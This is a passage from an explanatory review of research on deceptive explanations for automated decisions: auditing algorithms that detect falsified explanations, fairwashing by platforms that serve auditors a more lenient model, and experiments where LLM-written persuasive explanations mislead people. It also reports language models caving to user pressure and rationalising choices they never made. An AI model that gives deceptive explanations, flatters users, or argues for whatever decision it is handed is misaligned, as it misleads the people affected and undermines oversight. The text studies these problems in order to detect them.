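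Labels for such a detector would be hard to get outside a laboratory, because whoever supplies them must understand both the subject and the model. Schneider and colleagues therefore replaced up to 32 percent of the labels with wrong ones. The detector's accuracy fell, but it often stayed above chance even with 32 percent of the labels wrong.

The results for altered decisions are seriously limited because the researchers ran the detection experiment only on texts that the network had classified correctly, so a decision was wrong exactly when it had been altered. A detector could score well just by learning to tell positive reviews from negative ones, without learning anything about deception. This may explain why a simple detector beat a more complex one on altered decisions with supporting explanations, although the complex one mostly did better elsewhere. Such a detector would be of little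 use in a bank, where unaltered decisions can also be wrong.

### Detection without labelled examples

Schneider and colleagues also propose two algorithms for an auditor who has no labelled examples and can't run the provider's model. Both train imitations of the model and use them to estimate how much honest explanations vary. The first, the ConsistencyChecker, works as follows:

1. Collect texts from the provider, with the reported decision and explanation for each.
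2. Train a set of networks to reproduce the reported decisions. The experiments used 35, with different numbers of layers and different amounts of the data.
3. Use GradCAM to explain every reported decision with every network, and average the 35 scores for each word.
4. For each network, calculate the mean squared difference between its scores and those averages. Do the same for the provider's explanations.
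5. Check whether the provider's figure is an outlier.

Suppose the imitations differ from the average explanation by a mean of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the provider's explanations differ by 0.07, which is three standard deviations above the mean. If honest results follow a normal distribution, the chance of one this high is about 0.1 percent, so the explanations deserve investigation.

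The algorithm's published formula for the standard deviation needs to be corrected before use, because it divides by the number of networks outside the square root instead of inside it. With 35 networks, this makes the result about six times too small, so an ordinary provider one standard deviation from the mean would appear to be about six away.

The UsefulnessChecker instead measures how well the explanations predict the decisions, which is the idea behind decision fidelity. The auditor trains a classifier on 80 percent of the provider's explanations to predict the reported decisions, and tests its accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. The auditor repeats this with the explanations from each imitation. If the provider's explanations give unusually low accuracy, they are probably false.

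Both algorithms worked well above a certain strength of distortion and failed below it. With noise, they reliably caught every deceptive model once k reached 0.8, a level at which a word's score could shrink to a fifth of its true value or nearly double. The ConsistencyChecker reliably detected even small omissions and did much better on omissions than the UsefulnessChecker. Detection required stronger distortions for the scientific abstracts than for the film reviews. It was also easier when the imitations all shared one design and differed only in their training data, so an auditor benefits from knowing what kind of model the provider uses.

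The squaring in step 4 explains why a few large omissions are easier to find than many small ones. Suppose the imitations agree with the provider's real model about every word. Hiding one word with a score of 0.6 adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the sum of squared differences. Hiding six words with scores of 0.1 removes the same total score but adds only 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. Noise adds a²k²/3 on average for a word with score a, so raising k from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the signal 16 times stronger. These additions are visible only if they are large compared with the ordinary differences between the imitations. Hidden discrimination in job applications is therefore harder to find when gender shows up through many weak clues, such as a first name, a sports club or a women's college.

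Neither algorithm is designed to find altered decisions. The imitations learn from whatever decisions the provider reports, so both algorithms treat a refusal with a supporting explanation as consistent.

### Comparing the audit with outside evidence

More recent work also uses the term "fairwashing" for providers that mislead the auditor about the decisions themselves. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) note that regulators generally have to announce an audit in advance, so a platform can install a more lenient model beforehand and remove it afterwards. A provider can also tamper with the records it hands over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) works out how to shift a sample of records so that it looks fair, and studies whether statistical tests on the distribution of the data would detect the change.

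Auditors disagree about which evidence they can trust. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that platforms write their own disclosures under laws such as the EU AI Act, and that an auditor without access to the model can't verify them. Its method therefore relies only on the answers to the auditor's own queries. But those answers are no more trustworthy than the disclosures if the platform serves them through a special interface for auditors.

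In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose checking that interface against a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as the website its users see. Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. If the two sources describe people in the same way, a single mismatch is enough for the auditor to suspect fairwashing. But the descriptions usually differ. For example, a hiring platform's audit interface may have a field for gender while its public form accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the applicant's first name.

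The auditor can allow for wrong guesses. In the experiment, a rule based on the last letter of French first names was right 94.2 percent of the time, so an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons by accident. The auditor accuses the platform only if there are more than about a dozen, which keeps the risk of a false accusation near 5 percent.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a platform using a model trained on the Adult Income dataset, which approved women at only 24 percent of the rate for men. The fairness test required 80 percent, and the platform passed by changing 32 percent of women's refusals to approvals in its answers to the auditor. For example, if the real approval rates were 50 percent for men and 12 percent for women, this would raise the women's rate to 40 percent. The paper's general formula for the share of refusals a platform must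 change to pass is faulty, because it gives a negative number. The auditor caught the platform 70 percent of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons. Using around 340 made detection almost certain, but left fewer queries for estimating fairness.

The 70 percent figure is puzzling because the paper's formula for the chance of detection gives near certainty with only 127 comparisons. The difference may arise because the formula treats the 32 percent as a share of all comparisons, while the platform changed only some of the decisions about women.

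The auditor must also measure the accuracy of the guesses independently. If the platform supplied this figure, it could claim that the name rule was right only 66 percent of the time, and the auditor would then wrongly blame all the mismatches on bad guesses.

In lending, the second source could be the letters applicants received. Suppose a regulator enters our applicant's record into the bank's audit interface and gets an approval, while her letter says that the model refused her. The conflict would expose the employee's altered decision, however well the reason in the letter fits the model. The bank would have to explain the conflict, though it might have an innocent explanation, such as that the interface leaves out a bankruptcy check.

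### Access to the model's internals

When no outside evidence exists, the auditor needs to see more of the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained 1,500 small classifiers on artificial data and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The developer picks a similar input on which the model reaches the opposite decision with about the same confidence. A detector then sees the query and the response, and judges whether the model gave that response to that query.

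The detector's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. When the detector received only the yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Including the numerical score behind the decision raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last of the network's three hidden layers added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably preserves details that show the response belongs to somebody else's record. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

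Even with all this access, the average score was only about 0.69. The simulated developer also handed over genuine internal values, but for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues accept that a developer could fake these values too, and that detecting the fakes would require a more sophisticated detector and many more samples. A bank employee who overrules a model after it has run does not change its internal values, so an auditor with reliable access to them could see that the model had approved the loan.

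### From simulated to real providers

In all these experiments the researchers planted the deception themselves, so the results show how well a detector finds a known distortion in a known dataset, but not how many real providers deceive anyone. The datasets are also a poor match for most decisions that people contest. Predicting income from 1994 census data is different from deciding whether to grant a loan, and a film review contains far more words for an explanation to cite than a credit file has features.

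A real provider could also adapt by running a published detector on its own explanations and sending only those that pass. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested a company that did something like this, but Schneider and colleagues tested their supervised detector on the same kinds of distortion it was trained on. A detector that is 90 percent accurate on random omissions might not be as accurate on omissions that a lawyer has chosen carefully.

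High accuracy can also mislead when deception is rare. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 letters, 100 of them deceptive, and a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of both the honest and the deceptive letters. It would catch 90 deceptive letters but also flag 990 honest ones, so only about one in twelve flagged letters would be deceptive.

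## Experiments on whether people notice

The detectors in those experiments were programs. Researchers have also tested people, with different studies measuring whether people spot a false decision, how much they trust the system, or whether they change their beliefs or choices.

### Spotting altered decisions

Schneider and colleagues tested the employee's trick with film reviews instead of loans. They recruited 200 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant saw 25 reviews labelled positive or negative, with the words that supported the label highlighted. On average, half the labels were the network's own decisions. The rest were reversed, and GradCAM generated explanations supporting the reversed labels. One sample review calls a film enjoyable but ends by complaining that an actor was badly miscast, so it contains words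 that support even the wrong label.

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers removed people who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer all 25 times, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers. Mean agreement was 3.74 for true decisions and 3.58 for altered ones (p = 0.008). Schneider and colleagues conclude that these explanations may often fool most people, but that people as a group can still detect the deception.

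The question, though, was whether the label was correct, not whether it was the network's own. The network misclassified 13 percent of reviews, so altering a label sometimes corrected it.

Participants could also read the review, which should have made the task easy. If the reviews were a fair sample, about 87 percent of the true decisions were correct and about 87 percent of the altered ones were wrong. Perfect judges who used only the ends of the scale would have given the true decisions an average of about 4.5 and the altered ones about 1.5, a gap of 3 points. The actual gap was 0.16. The highlighting may have been very persuasive, or many participants may not have read the reviews. The sample review is nearly 120 words long, too long to read in five seconds. A group that saw labels without highlighting would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

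The statistics are also hard to interpret. Answers from one person aren't independent, because people differ in how readily they agree and in how much they notice. Participants rated both kinds of label, so differences in how readily they agree mostly cancel out, but differences in how much they notice don't. A better test would have compared each person's average ratings for the two kinds of label. The published figures also don't fit a test on 3,500 independent answers. A gap of 0.16 with a p-value of 0.008 would need a standard deviation of about 1.8, which on this scale would mean nearly every answer was 1 or 5.

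Every explanation in the study matched the stated label, so the study also did not test the researchers' assumption that people find true explanations the most convincing.

### Trust in a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied trust in a whole model instead of single decisions. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. Because the model was a set of readable rules, they could show it directly to some students and give others a surrogate.

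Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw one set of rules and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
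| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani don't give the group sizes, but they were small: 41 people in four groups is about ten each, and 9.1 percent is one person in eleven. A gap between 9 and 88 percent is still very unlikely to be chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

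The students could not have detected the deception from the last two surrogates, whose rules never mentioned race or gender. Other features in the data were correlated with both, so these rules could still reproduce almost all the model's decisions. The experiment shows that this practice, called fairwashing, can work on people with some legal training. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing in advance what the students wanted to see.

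Explanations from language models are more flexible than lists of rules. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people, from a US university and Mechanical Turk, to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AI answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and to say what they had based their trust on. Each person saw 40 questions, of which the AI answered 10 correctly and 30 incorrectly. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, write an explanation for every answer. They told it to persuade the reader that the answer was right, using an assigned style such as step-by-step reasoning, citations or flattery.

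| Ratings included | Mean trust in correct answers | Mean trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 4.75 | 4.38 |
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |

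Across all questions, people trusted wrong answers 0.37 points less than correct ones, so they noticed something. Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row, where trust was almost the same for both, but that row leaves out about a third of the ratings, and not at random. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, which removes their rating from the row.

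The results by difficulty matter more for the applicant. Trust in wrong answers was 1.29 points lower than trust in correct answers on easy questions, but slightly higher on hard ones. People could discount a persuasive explanation when they could check the answer. A credit decision is closer to a hard question because the applicant usually can't check it.

The experiment can't show how much of this trust came from the explanations, because the answer and explanation always changed together and nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation. Fan and colleagues also rank the styles, and the most persuasive combination raised trust by 0.91 points. But their design allows up to 126 combinations, with roughly 50 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some would score well by luck. The broader finding that citations and a neutral tone did better than flattery or sympathy is based on more data.

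Trust is also a poor measure of detection. Fan and colleagues count any trust rating from 1 to 3 as a detected attack when they study how trust changes over time. They report that trust in the next answer fell from about 4.1 after one detection to nearly 2 after ten in a row, but a person who distrusts everything would produce the same pattern without detecting anything.

### Belief in false headlines

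Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the explanation from the answer. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. About half the participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", while the rest also saw a reason. In both groups, about half the feedback was wrong. The researchers generated the reasons by prompting GPT-3 to complete either "This is true because" or "This is false because" for the same headline.

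In the regression estimates, a wrong label without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, in the wrong direction, so the label accounted for most of the combined effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may arise because ratings that start out mostly right have more room to move in the wrong direction. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down by 3 after a deceptive one. The comparison between wrong labels with and without explanations is better evidence, because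 both push ratings in the same direction.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also covers 610 people who rated trivia. One of its illustrations wrongly marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and presents as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange. The figures for headlines don't depend on the trivia, but the mistake shows how easily honest and deceptive explanations can be confused.

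GPT-3 is now several generations old. Fan and colleagues used a much newer model and again found that people placed fairly high trust in wrong answers, but the two experiments measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether newer models deceive people more effectively. In both experiments, the researchers also filtered the explanations before showing them, so the results describe selected explanations, such as a careful deceiver might send, rather than a model's unfiltered output.

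### Choosing a slower route

A change of belief doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested choices by showing 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, saw an AI agent recommend one that was typically longer, and chose again. The researchers imagined a shop owner paying to have drivers sent past the shop. They wrote four agents, each with its own style of explanation:

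- One gave a long, truthful lecture on topics such as traffic signals and topography, which added nothing useful.
- One compared its route only with even slower ones.
- One recited general formulas for distance and speed.
- One flattered the participant's refined taste.

The lecture and the selective comparison each changed people's choice more than 43 percent of the time, while the formulas did so 15 percent of the time and the flattery 18 percent. Of the 50 participants, 44 switched at least once. Afterwards, 88 percent chose to have one of the agents installed in their car, usually one of the two that had misled people most often.

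The map showed travel times throughout, so participants could have seen that the recommended route was slower. But the journey was imaginary, so a slower route had no consequences for them, and some may have switched out of curiosity or politeness. Masters and colleagues also give the percentage who switched at least once but not the number of attempts each person faced, and more attempts would raise that percentage. The success rates for each agent are more informative. The selective comparison resembles the bank letter in Martens and colleagues' example, which was true but left out gender.

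### Whether expertise helped

Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students all claimed at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge. Their knowledge didn't keep them from being misled, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 doctors with 22 computer science students. Participants saw chest X-rays with an area highlighted as the basis for a model's diagnosis, and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely this explanation matched the model. The researchers had made up the highlights and the scores, setting the scores either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2.

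Among doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly themselves, highlighting a medically sensible area instead of an irrelevant one raised the recommendation by 1.81 points when the score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. A high score instead of a low one made a difference of only 0.82 points for sensible areas and 0.11 for irrelevant ones, and neither was statistically significant. One doctor wrote that the highlighting was "more important than any F value stats". (The printed threshold for significance, 0.0001, is a slip. Dividing 0.05 by the 36 tests gives about 0.0014, which fits the results marked as significant.)

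The doctors were judging whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful. This kind of expertise is little help against a supporting explanation such as the letter about debts. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople instead based their trust on the score, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant.

General education did not clearly help either. In Fan and colleagues' study, people with a high-school diploma rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.37 on average, and people with a master's degree rated it at 4.38. The master's group told correct and wrong answers apart better because it trusted the correct ones more (4.95 against 4.63). Fan and colleagues describe more educated participants as more resistant because their trust fell further when the answer was wrong, but that larger fall came from their higher trust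 in correct answers.

In the headline experiment, people's scores on a test of their tendency to stop and reflect made no significant difference to how much incorrect feedback swayed them. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

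Attention to logic was more promising. Deceptive explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their statements reduced belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with logically valid ones. The effect on true headlines was not significant. Checking the logic of the letter about debts probably wouldn't expose it either.

### Warnings and other remedies

None of these experiments properly tested the effect of a warning. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, so the effect of that caution is unknown. Most of the students who saw the two surrogates without race or gender still trusted the model. The low scores in Han and colleagues' study came closest to a warning that varied, and the doctors gave them little weight. Fan and colleagues propose marking each citation or statistic in an explanation as verified or unverifiable,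 but they haven't tested the idea.

Changing the format may help more. Masters and colleagues built another agent that still recommended the wrong route but gave no explicit explanation, only a table ranking the routes by speed. It changed people's choice 10.7 percent of the time, compared with over 43 percent for the two most persuasive agents. Part of the improvement may come from the ranking, which put the evidence against the recommendation beside it.

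Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six law students query the biased model through an interactive tool, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Afterwards, only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is very small. A dishonest provider could also falsify the tool's answers, as it could in an audit.

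## Experiments on explaining a choice one did not make

The employee who refused the loan could have the bank's language model write the letter, by telling the model that it had made the refusal and asking why. Any reason the model gave would be a post-hoc rationalisation, because it didn't make the decision. Psychologists have long put people in this position, and researchers have recently done the same with language models.

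### Reasons people give for their own choices

People can be wrong about their reasons even for choices they did make. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by, supposedly for a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no.

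Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by remembering what did. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. Students read an extract from a novel, some with a passage describing a baby's messy crib and some without it. The passage had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of the students who had read it said that it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. If people who never had an experience give the same account of its causes as people who did, the account probably doesn't come from observing the experience. Such accounts can still be right when the real cause is the obvious one.

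Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stockings study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. For example, a shopper might correctly report that one pair felt softer without knowing that its position had shaped that impression.

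### Swapped faces

In the stockings study, participants gave wrong explanations for choices they had really made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, changed the choice that participants were asked to explain. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a magician's trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

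According to UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook, the 120 students noticed 13 percent of the switches immediately. They mentioned about another 10 percent later, after justifying the wrong face. Most of those who noticed a switch blamed a technical error. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. They compared the reasons people gave for switched and unswitched faces and found no differences in emotion, detail or confidence.

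Some participants may have noticed the switch but been too polite to object. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, although someone too polite to object during the experiment might also be too polite in the interview. The effect also occurs with food. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021) recounts that supermarket shoppers who had picked a favourite jam justified their choice while tasting the one they had rejected. *From change blindness to choice blindness* describes a follow-up with faces and abstract patterns. When tested later, people often remembered the switched picture as their own choice.

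### Swapped preferences about AI responses

AI companies pay people to compare pairs of model responses, and train new models on their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in this kind of task. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected as better, and asked them to justify the choice. The page didn't show the other response or identify which had been A and which B.

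Annotators objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 percent of the swaps went undetected. Wu sorted the justifications by the response they referred to:

| Justification | Trials | What the annotator wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | The page showing the wrong response |
| Recall | 69 (34.5%) | The response they had really chosen |
| Accepted | 42 (21%) | The substituted response |
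| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Neither in particular, as in "Good response. I like it" |

Wu describes an accepted swap involving the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. An annotator chose a response explaining that people had associated the planet Venus with the Devil. The swap replaced it with the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this response for its "specific and accurate information".

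Only the accepted justifications clearly show people inventing reasons for a choice they hadn't made. They make up 21 percent of the trials, while 91 percent of the trials went undetected. Annotators in the recall group gave reasons that fitted their original choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. Their justifications resemble the bank letter that refuses a loan but cites the applicant's high income. In both cases, the stated reason doesn't fit the reported decision but may be a true reason for the real one.

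Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator explicitly wrote that the page showed the wrong response; criticising the substituted response was not enough. Forty percent of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected to one but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire may have prompted some of these nine, but paid annotators also have little reason to interrupt their work to report a fault.

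Many of the original choices may also have been weak preferences, which are harder to remember when the other response appears in place of the chosen one. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

### Language models told they chose the other response

Wu gave the same kind of task to fifteen language models, most released in 2024 or 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses, chose one from each pair and gave its reasons. If it had chosen B, the next message stated that it had preferred A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent.

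In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 almost always objected to the false statement about its choice. In the one exception described here, it had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false statement it praised A as focused and clear and criticised the response it had originally chosen.

The models detected far more swaps than the annotators did, but the models' task was much easier because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the annotators had to rely on memory. A person with a written record would presumably have caught most swaps too.

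To find out how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the letter of the chosen response. Acceptance by DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Wu concludes that detection depends on shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring. The evidence varies by model. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, fell in one, and stayed near zero in six.

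The model's original answer, "B", also remained in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have caught every false statement by comparing it with "A". Having written no argument for B, the model may have noticed the mismatch and still explained why A was better because the message asked it to. The result for the applicant would be the same whether or not the model noticed, since a model that argues for whatever decision it receives will write the employee's letter.

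Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was "weak", defined as disagreeing with the dataset's human label. A model can disagree with the label and still be very confident, so this result doesn't show that uncertain models are easier to mislead.

### Yielding to pressure

Models behaved very differently when the user correctly stated their choice but disagreed with it. In this version the user called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. (Wu excluded two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.)

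A model that gives in to a user's objection has made a new decision, and may still be able to identify the old one. Its explanation is honest if it attributes the change to the objection. If it instead credits the merits of the other response, it is a rationalisation, even though the new decision is the model's own. A high rate of giving in therefore shows that a model's decisions are easy to change, but is little evidence of whether it can recognise a decision that somebody else has changed.

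### Favouring an answer labelled as one's own

A model may also keep an answer because the answer is shown as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes replacing that answer with "xx". In many trials they added advice attributed to an invented second model.

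The model changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when it could see the first answer, and in 32.5 percent when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The effect vanished when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed the answer in 33.2 percent of trials when it could see it and 31.3 percent when it couldn't.

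The model might have been copying, so Kumaran and colleagues tested this with an easier task that the model could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its answer with the wrong number, it changed that answer in 74.5 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent when they left the correct answer in place. It was therefore still using the question. But in about a quarter of trials, averaged over all the kinds of advice, it kept a wrong answer that it had never given.

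Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would justify. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37 percent, and the model would switch answers.

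This helps explain how models can stick to their answers yet also give in so easily to Wu's users. It also suggests that a bank shouldn't check an altered refusal by showing it to the model as the model's own decision and asking for a second opinion, since the label alone could make the refusal look more convincing. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used multiple-choice questions and didn't involve explanations.

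### A secret choice that did not exist

In Wu's experiment, each model had chosen a response before hearing the false statement. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examines a case with no earlier choice. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later he asked which option they had chosen.

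Each model named different options when the same text was repeated. A language model with fixed weights computes its state from the text so far, so its state at "DONE" was the same in every run. If one run then produced 3 and another 7, neither had already chosen its number at "DONE", because the difference arose only when the software picked a word for the final answer.

The models could stick to a secret choice when they were given one. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 percent. When Shkolnikov had the software sample an option from the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation, the model's later answers matched it about 99 percent of the time.

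Once an option was in the conversation, the models gave reasons for choosing it, even when there were none to report. In a comparison condition, the instructions supplied both the choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), and the models repeated that reason.

Shkolnikov uses this to criticise earlier work by Luo and colleagues, who asked models several times during a game which secret they were holding and interpreted the changing answers as an unstable belief. In Shkolnikov's version, answers changed in a similar way when no secret existed and hardly at all when one did. His games also contained scripted clues that eventually left only option 8 possible, so some of the changes may have been sensible responses to the clues.

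The argument rules out only a choice that differs between runs. A model could still favour the same option every time, which would give it something like a fixed choice to report. The experiment also supplied the word "DONE", so the models had nowhere to write down a number. A model that reasons in hidden text before it replies could write "8" there, and that choice would exist for as long as the model could read the text.

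### Whether there is a prior choice to be faithful to

A loan decision differs from the secret number because the model reads a file and computes a probability for each decision before anyone asks for reasons. Suppose again that it gives approval 60 percent and refusal 40 percent, and the software randomly picks refusal. A faithful explanation can identify what in the file made refusal 40 percent likely, but not what made this run end in refusal, because the same file and internal state would more often have led to approval. A letter that cites the applicant's debts as the reason for her refusal omits the random pick that determined the outcome.

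The same doubt applies to people. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Johansson and colleagues wrote that people can form detailed prior intentions, but that this is "not something that should be taken for granted" in everyday decisions. Someone who picks one of two similar faces on a slight leaning may have had no reason that they could later misreport. But they still picked a face, and the experimenter handed them the other one, so a decision can be altered even if it had no clear reasons behind it. A record of the choice is enough to show that it was altered, but judging the explanation requires knowing what produced the choice.

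### Forcing a word into the model's reply

Wu's models could detect a false statement by rereading the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prevented this by altering the conversation itself. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, showed the company's models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, he put a random word, such as "bread", into its reply. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

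This could still involve no self-knowledge. A model could reread the sentence, infer what it would probably have produced, and identify "bread" as unlikely. It could instead use what it had computed before the reply, including any representation of the word it was about to produce.

To distinguish between these possibilities, Lindsey changed the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 without changing the text. He recorded the activity associated with the word "bread", subtracted the average activity for many other words, and added the difference while the model processed the original sentence. The model then tended to accept the forced word as intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one case, it began to defend the word but then withdrew the defense because its explanation was too strange.

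Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran two controls. Adding the activity for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the activity for "bread" only after the forced reply. The model's answer therefore depended on what had been active inside it before the word appeared. If it had used only the visible text, it would still have answered that the word was an accident, because the text had not changed.

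The result doesn't prove that the model had stored an intention and looked it up. The added activity could also have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a likelier response when it worked out the answer again. Lindsey accepts that a model could use anything between the raw text and a finished intention. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. When asked directly about planted thoughts in a separate test, Opus 4.1 detected and named them only about 20 percent of the time.

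Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and doesn't rely on reading the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered that state as its own before describing it, though Lindsey did not show this directly. By this standard, Wu's results are not evidence of self-knowledge, even for the nine models that almost always objected, because the models could read their earlier choice in the conversation. The forced-word experiment provides better evidence because the record was false and the models still usually disowned the word.

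A bank employee could alter the record in the same way, by replacing "approve" with "refuse" in the model's earlier reply. The model might not detect the change, because a refusal is much less surprising than "bread". If the model had given refusal a 40 percent chance, the inserted refusal would look like something it could easily have produced, and it could cite the applicant's debts as the reason.

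## Language models whose stated answers or reasons differ from internal ones

A language model's reply can misrepresent what the model computed even when nobody edits it. Three things can disagree: the *internal answer*, which the model's computation favours, the *reported answer*, which the model writes, and the *stated reasons*, which it writes before or after the answer. This produces the same four combinations as before, with the internal answer in place of the model's score. For example, if the bank's language model internally favours approving our applicant but writes a refusal that cites her debts, the letter pairs an altered decision with a supporting explanation.

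Researchers have to estimate the internal answer. They do this in three ways, each with its own assumption:

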